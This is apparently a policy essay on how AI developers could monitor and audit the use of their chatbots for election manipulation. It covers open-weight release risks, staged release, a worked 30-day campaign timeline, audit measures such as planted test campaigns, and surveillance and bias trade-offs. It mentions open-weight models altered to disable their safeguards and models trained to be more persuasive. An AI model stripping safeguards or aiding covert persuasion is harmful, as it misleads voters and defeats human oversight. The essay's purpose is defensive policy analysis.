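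A developer might still slant its chatbot's answers only for some users, such as voters in a swing state. Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, used automated browsers and proxies to send queries as if from five EU countries and 15 US counties. This method can reveal differences by location, but not a slant that depends on what the chatbot remembers about a user. To detect that, researchers would need users to donate their conversations, or a regulator would have to inspect the developer's instructions to the chatbot.

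Publishing an audit may reduce the harm. In an experiment with 2,144 Americans, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that ChatGPT changed fewer minds after people had read a warning about its political bias. However, ChatGPT was arguing against economic beliefs that most economists reject. A false accusation of bias could lead voters to ignore accurate answers, so auditors need solid evidence before they publish a claim of bias.

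### Releases that cannot be recalled

Monitoring is useful only if the developer can act on the results. The developer of a hosted model can ban customers, add safeguards or withdraw the model. None of this works once people have downloaded the parameters. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that users have altered thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

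Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and the developer Z.AI have written guidance for releasing open-weight models. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because the developer can neither see misuse nor reverse the release. They list large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation among the risks that could stop a release. They also recommend assessing what a well-resourced group could make the model do with further training.

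That last recommendation is especially important for persuasion, since Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open-weight model considerably more persuasive in this way. A developer that plans to release a model's parameters should therefore test a copy trained to be as persuasive as possible. Testing only the model without that training would underestimate how persuasive a campaign could make it.

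OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Its framework says the company considers how it distributes a model when choosing safeguards, but the sentence about monitoring makes no exception for models that OpenAI can't monitor. The argument for monitoring instead of testing fails completely for these models.

Tse and colleagues suggest releasing a model in stages. Z.AI gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners first, then offered it as a hosted service, and published the parameters only after finishing its safety evaluations. A similar delay before publishing the parameters could give a developer some evidence about manipulation in real use while it can still decide to withhold them. The evidence wouldn't be conclusive, because a propagandist who knows that the parameters are coming can wait for them.

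After release, the developer can look for misuse of similar hosted models and track modified copies that people share publicly. It can also hide a watermark in the model's parameters, as the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes. The watermark could help investigators trace a suspicious model they obtain, but it wouldn't stop anyone from using the model.

The main argument for less caution is that another open-weight model adds little risk when similar ones are already available. Tse and colleagues accept this but warn that small increases can add up over many releases. They also expect that mainly well-resourced groups will misuse the largest models, because running them takes a lot of computing power. This is less reassuring for manipulation than for some other risks, since a smaller model may be persuasive enough.

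A hosted release is also only partly reversible. If the developer withdraws the model the day after an election, that doesn't undo any effect the model had on the vote.

### A 30-day campaign and a 45-day investigation

Suppose a consultancy's fake profiles hold 20,000 conversations a day for 30 days, and the vote is at the end of day 30. The developer's software flags the consultancy's accounts on day 6, but a full investigation takes 45 days, so the developer doesn't identify the client and ban the accounts until day 51, three weeks after the vote.

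The developer can limit the accounts and warn the platform without knowing who the client is, as long as it has strong evidence that one customer is writing in the voices of hundreds of invented residents. If it limits the accounts at the end of day 12, the consultancy needs only five days to switch to another model.

| Response | Days the campaign runs | Conversations held | Conversations prevented |
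|---|---|---|---|
| Ban when the investigation ends | 30 | 600,000 | 0 |
| Limit the accounts after day 12 | 25 | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| Also warn the platform, which removes the profiles after day 20 | 15 | 300,000 | 300,000 |

The developer's limits prevent 100,000 conversations, and the platform's action prevents another 200,000. How well monitoring works therefore depends on how quickly the developer shares what it knows, as well as how quickly it finds the accounts. If many people vote early, these figures overstate the benefit, because some will have voted before the developer acts.

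To finish by polling day, the full investigation would have to start 15 days before the campaign does. This may be possible, because the consultancy has to invent its residents and open their profiles beforehand, and investigators could look for this preparation. OpenAI set up a "war room" to monitor its products during the 2026 US midterms, as Parks (2026) reported in *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races* six days before polling day. A team like this can speed up urgent decisions, but only if investigators have already done much of the work.

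Acting early also means acting on weaker evidence. If the developer wrongly limits an honest campaign's accounts on day 12, the campaign could spend its most important weeks without a tool it relies on. The developer should let the campaign appeal to a person who can restore access within a day or two.

### How an auditor could judge a programme

An auditor needs evidence of what a programme misses as well as what it catches. The following measures would give a reasonable picture:

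| Measure | How to obtain it | What should cause concern |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Plant test campaigns without telling the investigators | The programme finds loud campaigns but misses quiet ones |
| Time to detection | Compare the first suspicious request with the first limit, the first warning and the voting dates | Most action comes after voting starts |
| Share of cases found internally | Record what started each investigation | Outsiders keep finding the largest operations |
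| Wrongful bans | Recheck a random sample of bans and rejected appeals | Errors fall mostly on one political side |
| Outside verification | Give independent reviewers the underlying evidence | The company chooses which cases they see |
| A trigger for restricting the model | Read the company's framework | The framework has no trigger, or the trigger has no number or deadline |

To plant a test campaign, the auditor would arrange it with a few senior managers, open accounts under different names, and ask the model for the kind of text a real operation would need. The claims should be fictional, and nobody should post them. Some campaigns should be hard to notice, and some should use languages the developer has less experience with. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* argues that a lack of data in African languages may limit defences, so a monitoring programme that works in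 English could fail in Amharic.

The auditor should plant enough campaigns to estimate the detection rate reasonably precisely. If investigators found 18 out of 20, the measured rate would be 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. The test also wouldn't measure detection through tips from platforms and journalists, because the planted campaigns would never appear in public.

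A company may find 90% of its known cases itself because its investigators are excellent, or because outsiders have no way to find the cases it misses. This percentage is more informative alongside the detection rate from planted campaigns.

Under its framework, OpenAI "may" seek outside experts' opinions, but it doesn't have to. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes accounts, likely from China, that generated comments blaming AI data centres for rising electricity prices. OpenAI had good reason to ban a covert foreign campaign, but it also needs data centres, so it has an interest in how that debate turns out. Outside reviewers should see the evidence in such cases so that the public doesn't have to rely on the company's word alone.

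When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it records foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for doing so might no longer hold. It could add a trigger for manipulation to this record. The trigger could be that investigators find, within six months, two unrelated operations that each used the model to hold private conversations with more than 10,000 voters. OpenAI would then repeat its persuasion tests within 30 days and restrict automated political messaging in the meantime. The numbers are debatable, but any such rule would connect what investigators learn about customers to a decision about the model.

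### Surveillance and political bias

Civil liberties advocates can object that improving a monitoring programme also makes it more effective for surveillance. People may stop asking chatbots about politics if they think someone is watching, and a government could demand the records. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* warns that overly broad monitoring could enable surveillance of legitimate users.

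A developer can reduce this danger by looking for coordination and false identities instead of particular opinions, as Schroeder and colleagues recommend for platforms. It could also limit whose conversations investigators may read and delete the records on a fixed schedule. These measures don't remove the problem, because protest groups and trade unions coordinate too, and some of their members have good reasons to hide their names. The loss of privacy is also a reason to test before release, because a developer doesn't have to examine voters' private conversations to learn what it can learn from consenting volunteers.

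Critics can also object that monitoring will favour one political side, and Antonakaki and Ioannidis found some support for this. When they set their meaning-based detector to catch 80% of the channels in one quiet campaign, it wrongly flagged 27% of the channels aligned with Iran, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels, and no Israeli ones. During the war between Iran and Israel, a detector that compared wording wrongly flagged 62.5% of Israeli channels, though there were only eight in the data. The detectors had no information about anyone's politics. They mostly flagged channels that resembled one another, often because those channels relied on the same sources.

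In the simulated Telegram, the detectors also flagged some ordinary channels that had picked up a campaign's claims. A platform that banned accounts on this basis would punish people whom the campaign had deceived.

Developers can respond by publishing error rates for each political group, having a person review every ban, and applying the same rules to domestic parties as to foreign governments. Regulators could require these steps, but Schroeder and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed rules to punish platforms selectively. The auditor should therefore be independent of both the company and the government, particularly when the government is seeking re-election.
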